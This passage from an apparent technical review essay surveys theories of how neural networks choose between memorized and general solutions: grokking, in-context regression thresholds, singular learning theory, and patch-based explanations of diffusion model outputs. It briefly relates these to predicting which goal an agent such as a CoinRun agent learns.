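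Jeffares and van der Schaar still recommend using grokking to test broader theories, and they credit research on it with better ways to track what changes inside a network while its accuracy is flat. They also cite work in which performance on unfamiliar kinds of input kept improving after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off.

Song and Ye's results also suggest why large datasets should rarely produce a delay. If memorization slows as data grow relative to the model, the model should learn the rule first. The two solutions would still compete, but test accuracy would not jump late. A language model in pretraining, which sees far more text than it can store, would then be unlikely to grok, while the same model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples could memorize them quickly. However, the figure of 0.785 bits per parameter and the fitted curves come from tiny transformers on one kind of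 task, so they can't be used to calculate which solution a real language model would reach first.

### Where speed and cost disagree

For ordinary grokking, both accounts predict the same curve, because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes, and the rule also incurs a smaller penalty on the weights. Other combinations of learning speed and penalty size show what each factor contributes, when training is long and the penalty is strong enough to affect the outcome.

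| Arrives first | Cheaper | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| wrong solution | right solution | rises late (grokking) |
| right solution | right solution | rises at once |
| wrong solution | wrong solution | stays low |
| right solution | wrong solution | rises, then falls (misgrokking) |

In the first and last rows, the solution that arrives first is not the one with smaller weights, so the result depends on when training stops and whether anything pushes the network towards smaller weights. A theory based only on weight size does not predict the move to a solution with larger weights that Kumar and colleagues observed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that weight norm and grokking are often correlated, but that it remains unclear whether one causes the other.

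An experiment could test whether the solution a network learns depends on the size of the weights it requires or on how soon training reaches it. In a homogeneous network, multiplying the output by α lets every circuit produce the same logits with weights that are smaller by a common factor. This changes neither which circuit needs the smaller weights nor the critical dataset size, but it strongly affects how fast features change. Researchers could train such networks on modular addition with several values of α and a range of dataset sizes, starting once from random weights and once from weights that already compute the rule. If weight size determines the solution, every series of runs should switch from memorization to the rule at the same dataset size, given enough time. If the solution is instead the one training reaches first, the switch should move with α and with the starting point.

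Varma and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. In their ungrokking runs, networks that started with the rule needed only about half as many examples to reach the same final test accuracy as a network that started from random weights. The starting point therefore mattered, at least for as long as those networks trained.

Timing solutions separately could also help predict which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, researchers could train one set of agents on levels where only running right earns the reward and another on levels where only reaching the coin does, then compare how long each goal takes to learn. If running right takes much less training, the speed account predicts that agents will learn it first when both goals earn the same reward, and switching would then earn them nothing more. As with the efficiency account, researchers would have to think of both goals beforehand.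 Song and Ye's offset is also a reason to treat separately measured times as only a rough guide to what happens when one network could learn either solution.

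## Transformers that either memorize tasks or learn the general rule

In grokking, a network first memorizes answers and later learns a rule. Some transformers do the reverse, starting with a method that works for any task of a certain kind and ending with one that works only for the tasks in their training data. The clearest experiments use *in-context linear regression*, in which a network must infer a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. Both methods are explicit formulas, so researchers can calculate each one's output for any prompt and check which one the network's output matches.

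### Two formulas for one prompt

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed set of M tasks from a normal distribution, where each task is a list w of eight numbers. To make each training sequence, they picked one task from the set, drew 16 random inputs x and calculated each output as y = w · x plus a little noise. The transformer had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs, without being given w.

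Memorization here means storing the M tasks. Storing individual examples would be useless, because the inputs and the noise are new in every sequence. Both solutions estimate w from the prompt and then predict ŵ · x.

- *The memorizing solution* takes a weighted average of the stored tasks, ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ. The weight pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, so tasks that fit the prompt well dominate.
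- *The general solution* is ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y contain the inputs and outputs in the prompt. It fits a line to the examples but pulls the estimate towards zero, because part of each output may be noise. The training tasks don't appear in the formula.

Suppose that w is a single number, the slope of a line, and that the only training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1. With σ² = 0.25, and examples in which the noise happens to be zero, the two formulas give these estimates:

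| Examples in the prompt | True slope | Memorizing solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with x = 1 and y = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One, with x = 1 and y = 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Four, each with x = 1 and y = 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The memorizing solution has the lowest possible loss on the training source, even on sequences the network has never seen, so it also has the lower test error. The general solution is better only on new tasks. If a new task has a slope of 2, for example, the memorizing solution will not infer that slope, however much evidence the prompt contains.

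### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained performed like the memorizing formula. With more tasks, they began to do much better than that formula on new tasks.

The researchers then kept the set of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training moved the network towards memorization. Above it, more training moved the network closer to ridge regression, although the memorizing solution would have had a lower training loss. This is unexpected because every extra sequence is further evidence about the same tasks, which should favor memorization however many tasks there are. A standard run with 32,768 tasks included about 3,900 sequences for each one, so the network had many chances to learn them.

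To check whether the network was still memorizing, only imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored task in the memorizing formula by whatever amount gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred formula.

The threshold depends on the network and its training. A smaller transformer switched from memorizing to the general rule somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold in the larger network but made its performance somewhat worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The number of stored examples needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length, so the transformers needed far less task variety than the memorizing formula would.

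### A general ability that fades

A network below the threshold may still learn the general solution for a while before losing it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of reversal in an image-labeling task. The transformers saw eight labeled handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. The ninth character was always among the first eight, so a network could copy its label from the prompt. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could also memorize the labels.

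The researchers tested which method a network used by giving characters new labels at random within a prompt, so that only a network that used the prompt could do better than chance. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on this test first rose and then gradually declined. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. The training loss kept falling during the decline, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the network was losing its ability to use new information.

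A penalty on large weights prevented the decline, at least for as long as Singh and colleagues trained. They infer that copying from the prompt needs smaller weights than memorizing the labels, which fits the efficiency account of grokking. However, networks with the penalty memorized few or none of the labels. The researchers suspect that without the penalty, memorization eventually replaces copying because a network can never match a character to the prompt perfectly, so memorizing the labels still lowers the loss a little.

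None of this shows that language models lose the ability with long training. Singh and colleagues trained only small networks. They also found that the ability declined more slowly with more kinds of character, or with a moderate mix of common and rare ones, and natural language has both properties.

### The free energy of a solution

*Singular learning theory* offers one explanation of why a network learns the general solution despite its higher loss, and why any early advantage of that solution does not last. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can compute the same function. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used a result from the theory to argue that a simpler, slightly less accurate solution can be favoured while data are limited.

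Its central formula gives the *free energy* of a solution, where lower is better:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of effective complexity. A rough derivation takes four steps.

1. After n examples, Bayesian inference gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to e^(−nL), multiplied by whatever probability it had beforehand.
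2. Weights near the best ones for a solution have a slightly higher loss. If the excess is ε, their probability is lower by a factor of e^(−nε), so only weights with an excess below about 1/n matter much.
3. The volume of weights with an excess below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. At ε = 1/n, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ).
4. The total probability of the solution is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is nL + λ log n.

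The two-weight model used earlier has a loss of ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero along a line. The weights with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss were ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², it would be zero only where both weights equal 1. The weights with a loss below ε would then form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ would be 1.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, describes the general pattern in an interview with Filan (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*). If the loss near a solution is a sum of d squares, λ is d/2, however many other weights the network has. A difference of 20 in λ is then like having 40 more weights that need exact values.

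Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss 0.001 lower than the general solution's and a λ 20 higher. The amounts below are its advantage from the lower loss and its penalty from the higher λ.

| Examples n | Gain from lower loss, 0.001n | Cost of complexity, 20 ln n | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | general |
| 248,000 | 248 | 248 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 276 | memorizing |

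The gain grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so the more accurate solution is always favored once n is large enough. The switch is abrupt. The odds are about 2,400 to 1 for the general solution at 240,000 examples and about 40,000 to 1 against it at 260,000.

### Why the general solution comes first

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this trade-off to explain what happens during in-context regression. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on 1 to 32,768 tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing formula, a pattern Panwar and colleagues had already noticed. With 182 or 256 tasks, the networks ended between the two, and with 362 or more they came close to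 ridge regression and stayed there.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most, to the outputs of all these networks over training. They didn't include either formula in the analysis, yet the second most important direction corresponded to the difference between the two. Below the threshold, networks trained on more tasks moved further towards ridge regression before memorizing the tasks.

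The free energy formula suggests why. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution should have a lower loss and a lower λ than the general one, so training goes directly to it. With more tasks, the memorizing solution needs a higher λ to store them, and its advantage in loss shrinks because the stored tasks begin to resemble the whole normal distribution. Training should then favor the general solution at first and the memorizing solution later. With very many tasks, training ends before that switch happens. If the gap in loss in the example above were a hundred times smaller, the memorizing solution would overtake the general one only after about 35 million examples.

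To test this, Carroll and colleagues calculated the losses of the two formulas, and the gap did shrink as the number of tasks grew. They had to estimate λ from trained networks, so they let the weights move randomly near the trained solution and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby weights work almost as well, so λ is low. Among the networks that ended up memorizing, λ generally rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detours began.

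But the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, although the explanation requires it to keep rising as networks store more tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned only part of the memorizing solution. Their test is also qualitative, because they predicted which networks should make a detour but not the step at which each would turn back.

### Predicting a transformer's outputs through training

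A related theory does give numbers. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, borrowed an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to the data under limits on the learner. They assumed that a transformer's output is a mixture of the two solutions:

output = p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (general prediction)

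For the prompt with x = 1 and y = 1 in the earlier example, the predictions at x = 1 are 1.00 and 0.80. If p is 0.25, the transformer should output 0.85.

The share p depends on the training time N through the log odds

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)(L_gen − L_mem) − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2

L is again the loss on the training tasks. K is the complexity of a predictor, which the researchers estimated by writing the predictor as a program and compressing the code and its data with standard software. The memorizing predictor must include the list of tasks, so its K grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ account for how fast a particular transformer learns from data and how strongly it favours simplicity. Unlike the penalty λ log n, the complexity term does not grow during training.

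Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the outputs of transformers at some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then predicted the outputs at others without looking at the weights. Besides regression, they used a classification task and a game in which the network is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. A memorizing network identifies which training urn the balls came from, while a general one counts the colours. They compared predicted and actual outputs for 72 grids of training times and numbers of tasks, with networks of different widths and prompts of different lengths.

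| Setting | Match with the transformer's outputs | Correlation between predicted p and measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

The measured position is how close the transformer's outputs are to each of the two solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not fit their constants to it. Matching this position is more telling than matching the outputs, because the two solutions often give similar answers on training tasks, so even a mixture in the wrong proportions could match the outputs fairly well.

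The theory also led to a new prediction. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which the memorizing solution takes over:

N* = [(K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2 / (γ(L_gen − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α))

If α is ½, for example, doubling the ratio in the brackets makes the wait four times as long. Adding tasks raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so the wait should grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn game, although the last two observed transitions deviated from the predicted curve.

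If this is right, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may only be the number of tasks above which memorization takes longer than anyone trains. In the urn game, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorization. But when Raventós and colleagues tested this possibility by training their smaller network four times as long, the threshold didn't move. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open, listing too little training as one possible reason why their networks kept using ridge regression, along with limited capacity and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

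The two teams also disagree about what to call the general solution. Raventós and colleagues describe it as non-Bayesian, because a Bayesian who started from the list of training tasks would use it to make predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same behaviour is rational for a Bayesian who also starts with a preference for simple predictors.

Two limits matter for inner alignment. Wider networks memorized more, and Wurgaft and colleagues accounted for this by fitting a lower β for each greater width. Their formula therefore describes the effect of width but would predict it for a new size only if the trend in β continued. They also compared predicted and actual outputs only on sequences from the training tasks. For a prompt from a new task, such as x = 1 and y = 2 with p = 0.25, the mixture would predict 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 1.60 = 1.45, but they leave testing such predictions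 to future work.

### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Bayesian inference considers every setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Murfet told Filan that there is so far no rigorous justification for applying results about Bayesian inference to gradient descent. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents this step as a modelling choice. Researchers approximate training by an idealized Bayesian process, derive predictions and check them on real networks. This is reasonable, but confidence in the formula should depend on how well its predictions hold up in those checks.

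The checks so far are mixed. The formula correctly orders the two solutions in the transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained, but it predicts an abrupt switch, whereas in-context learning faded gradually in the image experiments. It also cannot explain grokking without further terms. If the rule fits the training data as well as memorization does and has a lower λ, it should be favoured from the start, with no delay. Carroll and colleagues point out that smaller terms omitted from the formula could account for such transitions. Another possible reason is that an optimizer can get stuck far from the solutions that Bayesian inference would favour, as suggested by the experiment in which swapping weights shortened the delay before grokking.

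Even for Bayesian inference, the formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data and very many weights, the approximation error could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. The crossover figure of 248,000 examples is therefore reliable only if the omitted terms cancel.

The coefficient λ is also hard to use for forecasting. It depends on the architecture, and Carroll and colleagues could measure it only in networks that had already learned one solution or the other. Like the progress measures for grokking, it helps explain a training run afterwards. To forecast which solution an untrained network will reach, a theorist would have to calculate λ for each candidate, and mathematicians have exact values or limits for only a few simple kinds of network. The compressed size that Wurgaft and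 colleagues used is available before training, but it ignores how easily a transformer can carry out a given program, so the fitted constants have to make up for that.

### Whether the favoured functions are the right ones

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) raises a different objection, which would hold even if gradient descent were perfectly Bayesian. He argues that networks generalize because they are biased towards simple functions, and that the puzzle is where this bias comes from. The learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set, which need not be related to how simple or plausible the function is.

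A model with one weight shows that λ depends on how the model computes a curve as well as on the curve itself. The model's curve has a coefficient c, which it computes as c = w³. If the correct value of c is 0, the loss near the solution is proportional to w⁶ and λ is 1/6. If the correct value is 5, the loss near the solution is approximately quadratic and λ is ½, so the model has a lower complexity at 0. If the formula is instead c = 5 + w³, the model can represent exactly the same curves, but λ is 1/6 at 5 and ½ at 0. Skalse's own counterexample is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials, built so that the function with the lower λ is one that most people would consider a worse guess.

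In the discussion of Skalse's post, one defender of the theory thought it had come close to explaining how a model with far more weights than examples can generalize at all. He agreed that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, and that some expository posts had left readers with the wrong impression. But he argued that it turns this second, vague question into a more precise one, namely why networks trained on natural data reach solutions with a low λ.

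Skalse accepted that this was real progress, that his polynomial model was pathological, and that λ is probably correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this correlation is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theory's mathematics. He would rather study directly which functions a network's weights can produce and how often. Another commenter replied that Skalse had not explained the preference for simple functions either.

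The regression experiments don't settle this, because the researchers decided which solution counted as right. Ridge regression generalizes well because the new tasks come from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. If a network were only ever given its training tasks, the memorizing solution would be better, and its λ would be unchanged.

The missing assumption would have to connect λ to the goal the designers intended, as CoinRun shows. Both goals fit its ordinary training levels, so if we treat reward as the loss, the nL terms cancel and only the difference in λ log n remains. More levels of the same kind then only strengthen the preference for the goal with the lower λ, and the formula gives no reason to think the designers intended that goal.

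### Candidates supplied in advance

Wurgaft and colleagues found the two solutions they compared by asking which predictor would be best for the training tasks and which would be best for the distribution the tasks came from. They didn't have to examine a network's internals. Their way of finding candidate solutions is more general than the one in the efficiency account of grokking, because it can be applied before any network has trained.

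The theory still requires researchers to list the right predictors. In a similar experiment with sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, Park and colleagues identified four solutions, because networks could also differ in whether they tracked single symbols or pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their theory to extend easily to such cases. But if a network learned something that was not on the list, a mixture of the listed predictors could only approximate it, and a good fit on the training tasks would not guarantee a good fit on new ones.

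The method also requires a precise description of the wider distribution. The researchers drew the tasks in these experiments themselves, so they could write the best predictor for all possible tasks as a formula. Raventós and colleagues note that it is much less clear how to divide a language model's training text into tasks, or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. Until someone can do that, nobody can calculate whether a language model is above or below such a threshold, or write down the general solution to compare it with.

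## Image generators whose outputs a formula predicts

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or English text. But for one kind of image generator, researchers have found a formula that uses the training images themselves to predict fairly accurately which new picture a trained network will produce.

### Removing noise step by step

These generators are *diffusion models*. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, count them among the main tools for generating images, video and proteins, and increasingly text. To train one, engineers add random noise to the training images and train a network, the *denoiser*, to estimate the originals. The loss is the squared difference between estimate and original, averaged over many noise levels. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise, moves it part of the way towards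 the denoiser's estimate, lowers the noise level and repeats. These steps can be deterministic, in which case the starting noise determines the image.

Suppose that each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and 1. Noise of standard deviation σ turns the original into y. The originals 1 and −1 then have probabilities proportional to e^(−(y−1)²/2σ²) and e^(−(y+1)²/2σ²). The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of the two originals, weighted by these probabilities, which simplifies to

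D(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

This is the exact minimizer of the training loss. Suppose y starts at 2 with a noise level of 4, and each step halves the noise level and moves y halfway to the estimate.

| Noise level σ | Current value y | Estimate D(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The value ends at 1. Each step at least doubles the size of y/σ², so every positive starting value ends at 1 and every negative one at −1. This generator cannot produce 0.3, even if the training numbers came from a source that often produces it.

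With real images, too, the exact minimizer is a weighted average of all the training images, with weights proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), much like the memorizing solution in the regression experiments. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the output becomes a training image. A theory that assumed perfect optimization would therefore predict pure memorization. Large commercial models do reproduce some of their training images, but most of what well-trained models generate is new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from a failure to fully minimize the training objective.

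### Different training faces, same new face

Networks tend to miss the objective in the same way, although they could miss it in countless ways. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on photographs of faces. The two networks in a pair shared no training images and were then given the same starting noise.

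When trained on up to 100 images each, the networks reproduced their own training faces, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 images, the outputs resembled training faces but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any in either training set. Their error on training images also matched their error on new ones, but the near-identical outputs are stronger evidence of generalization.

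Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found similar agreement between architectures. They compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks and a transformer, and counted how often two models turned the same noise into images that a copy detector rated as closely matching. Even the least similar pair matched 70% of the time. The other kinds of image generator they tested did not show this agreement.

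But when the models had to fill in a missing part of an image, convolutional networks agreed much less with transformers, though models of the same type still agreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The method for filling in images uses an extra term that may depend on the architecture, and it gives the denoiser inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the second reason is right, these models resemble the BERT copies, which agreed on familiar sentences and differed on unusual ones.

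Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the networks' success to how they remove noise. Near a given image, a denoiser splits the image into patterns and multiplies each by a factor. The best factor for a pattern of strength s is s²/(s² + σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise. This factor is 0.9 when the pattern is three times as strong as the noise and 0.2 when it is half as strong. In the trained networks, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the image. Networks trained on artificial images still partly kept these waves when other patterns would have worked better, which is good evidence of an inductive bias. However, according to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), transformers don't appear to favour such waves, so the waves are unlikely to be the whole reason the two architectures agree.

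Agreement suggests that theorists can look for one answer that holds for many networks, though it doesn't show that the networks are right, since they could share a bias.

### The best denoiser that uses only patches

The example with two training numbers also shows how a limit on the denoiser can produce new outputs. If the denoiser has to be a straight line, the best one is y/(1 + σ²). *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that a linear denoiser generates a bell curve with the mean and covariance of its training data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the model now produces numbers near 0.3 quite often, even though the data and the loss are unchanged.

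Kamb and Ganguli applied this idea to convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. They assumed two limits on such a network. *Locality* means the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around that pixel. *Equivariance* means the network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then derived the denoiser with the lowest training loss under these limits.

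1. *With no limits*, the best denoiser compares the whole noisy image with every training image, and generation ends in a copy.
2. *With locality*, the best estimate for a pixel comes from comparing the patch around it with the patches at the same position in the training images. Pixels far apart can draw on different training images.
3. *With equivariance too*, the comparison includes patches from every position in every training image.
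4. *At the edges*, most networks surround the image with zeros, which reveal where the border is. Patches at the border are therefore compared only with training patches that touch it in the same way.

Apart from a rescaling of the images and the correction for edges, the estimate for pixel x is

D(y)ₓ = Σ wₚcₚ, with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖yₓ − p‖²/2σ²)

where p runs over all training patches, cₚ is the colour at the centre of patch p, and yₓ is the patch of the noisy image around x. Like tanh(y/σ²), this is an average weighted by probability, but over patches instead of whole images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if generation settles down, every pixel ends with exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

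Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The generator can produce any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the three-by-three-pixel patch centred on it. Vertical stripes qualify if they are at least two pixels wide, because a pixel at the edge of a black stripe has six black pixels and three white ones in its patch. A black square on white does not qualify, because a corner pixel has only four black pixels in its patch. If the image is 32 pixels wide and its left and right edges join up, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million possible images.

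### Comparing pictures one by one

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The table gives the median r² for each collection of images. An r² of 1 would mean the formula accounts for all the variation between pixels. ResNets and U-Nets are two kinds of convolutional network.

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
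|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract reports slightly higher values for the best network on some collections, such as 0.95 on CIFAR-10.

The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothes sometimes generate trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula often produces the same extra limb from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels across. Pixels further apart than that can no longer influence each other directly, so nothing ensures that trousers have only two legs.

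However, the formula partly depends on the trained networks. The best patch size shrinks as the noise falls, and Kamb and Ganguli set it at each noise level by examining the networks. The U-Net's figure for faces also comes from a different version of the formula, which compares patches only at the same position. Their explanation is that this U-Net can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position, which helps because eyes and mouths are in similar places in most photographs. This is plausible, but they gave it after seeing which version fitted. The same U-Net architecture did not appear to use position that way on the other three collections.

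The match is weaker for networks with *attention* layers, which can break the locality assumption by combining information from any two parts of an image. On 100 images from one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies training images, so patches still explain much of the result. In many cases, the network seemed to turn the patch formula's jumble into a recognizable object with a clearer outline and a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how attention does this. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) tests when attention in diffusion transformers selects more useful parts of an image than a fixed rule would.

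### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) also found that, at low and moderate noise, averages over training patches describe trained denoisers better than the exact minimizer does. A network may use small patches because its architecture forces it to, or because distant pixels help little. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second reason. It shows that the best linear denoiser is local in much the same way as deep networks, although its form does not require this.

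An example with two pixels shows why. Suppose each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the noisy values are y₁ and y₂. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the best linear estimate of the first is 0.5y₁, which gives the second no weight. If their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbours, the best estimate is 0.37y₁ + 0.28y₂. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, this becomes 0.95y₁ + 0.04y₂, so the neighbour hardly matters. The correlations between pixels can explain both why the patches are small and why they shrink as the noise falls.

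If this is right, theorists could use the data to choose the patches without examining a trained network. Lukoianov and colleagues built a formula from such correlations and report that it matches a deep network's estimates better than earlier formulas did. On specialized collections of images, the regions that mattered for a pixel had very different shapes.

Levine and Weiss object that the data can't be the whole explanation. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and gave them all the same starting noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version that shrinks the image four times, and so draws on a larger area for each pixel, mostly copied its training images. A version that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Using fewer channels (parallel sets of features) blurred the pictures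 even though each pixel still drew on the same area, so locality can't be the whole explanation either.

The exact minimizer, which is the best possible denoiser for the training images, supports their first point because it compares whole images. Distant pixels may be useless for cleaning up a new face, but they are very useful for recognizing a face the network has already stored. The data therefore favour local denoisers only if something else stops the network from memorizing.

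### The time before memorization

A network's architecture can permanently prevent memorization, but a network may also not memorize because its training ends too early. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At regular intervals during training, they measured the quality of the generated faces and the share that were copies. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

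For a network with four million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images. The network began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image. With 1,000 images, it therefore generates good new faces from about step 100,000 to step 300,000. With 10,000 images, this period lasts until about step 3,000,000. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images starts copying before its pictures are good.

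Doubling the network's width halved both times, so this minimum number of images stayed about the same. Larger training sets still delayed memorization in proportion to their size when every step used the whole set, so that all networks had seen each of their images equally often. The delay therefore wasn't only due to the network seeing each image less often.

The two-number example helps show why copying takes so long. At a noise level of 0.1, the exact minimizer tanh(y/σ²) jumps from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as y goes from −0.03 to 0.03. The exact minimizer for thousands of images is full of such jumps, and networks tend to learn smooth functions before abrupt ones. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times for a simpler network with fixed random features, which trains only its last layer. As with the tangent kernel, eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each part of the function.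 They fall into two separate groups, one giving the time needed for good generation and the other giving the time needed for memorization, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. Once there are more examples than features, this network can no longer memorize them all, however long it trains.

This order is the opposite of grokking, where memorization comes first. It also means that the patch formula and the theory of two times make different predictions about longer training. A network that can only use small patches can copy a whole image only by chance, but a U-Net that can use the whole image may start copying if training continues. For such a U-Net, the patch formula would at best describe one stage of training.

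Most engineers train diffusion models with Adam, but Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum for the faces. In their tests on artificial data, the same two times appeared with Adam, but after far fewer steps. Their U-Nets had between 1 million and 16 million weights, so the figure of 300 steps per image is not a rule for commercial models.

### Why prediction worked here

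Asking which picture a network will make from given noise is a better question than asking how low its loss is. The better question wasn't enough by itself, because the exact minimizer of the loss also gives a prediction for any starting noise, and that prediction is wrong for well-trained models. The mathematics Kamb and Ganguli used, a probability-weighted average, was already standard. They kept the assumption of perfect optimization and changed only what information the denoiser could use, so the assumptions about architecture contributed most to their prediction, even if part of the locality turns out to come from the data.

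It mattered that the outputs were images mainly because this made the formula easy to test. Each starting noise leads to one picture, so researchers can compare the predicted picture with the generated one pixel by pixel. Thousands of starting noises give thousands of separate tests, and a wrong theory would fail them visibly. An equally correct formula would have been much less convincing if the outputs had been harder to compare.

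Another advantage is that the formula needs no description of what faces or clothes look like, because it uses the training images directly. But it hardly summarizes what the network does. With 1,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, one denoising step compares about a thousand patches of the noisy image with about a million training patches, which takes roughly a billion comparisons. Someone has to run that calculation to find out what the network does with a given input, and the formula doesn't list the inputs that lead to bad results.

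The formula gives an output for every input, including inputs unlike a noisy training image. But Kamb and Ganguli's comparisons started from ordinary random noise, which the networks had been trained to remove. Agreement dropped when Zhang and colleagues had models fill in missing parts of images, which is a reason to test the formula on such tasks before relying on it there.

The patch theory doesn't carry over directly to language models that predict the next word. Noise can turn any image into any other, if only with a tiny probability, so the training loss determines a best estimate for every noisy image. A language model's loss is lowest when its predictions match how often each word followed the same opening in the training text. The loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts after an opening that never occurred there, so those predictions depend entirely on the model's inductive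 bias. Theorists would need an assumption about that bias comparable to locality for images. Attention makes such an assumption harder to find, because it lets a prediction draw on any earlier word.

Texts are also harder to compare than pictures. Changing one word early in an answer can change everything after it, while two answers with almost no words in common can give the same advice. A theory of language models would therefore have to predict some property of the answer, such as whether the advice is harmful.

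## Narrow fine-tuning that makes language models broadly harmful

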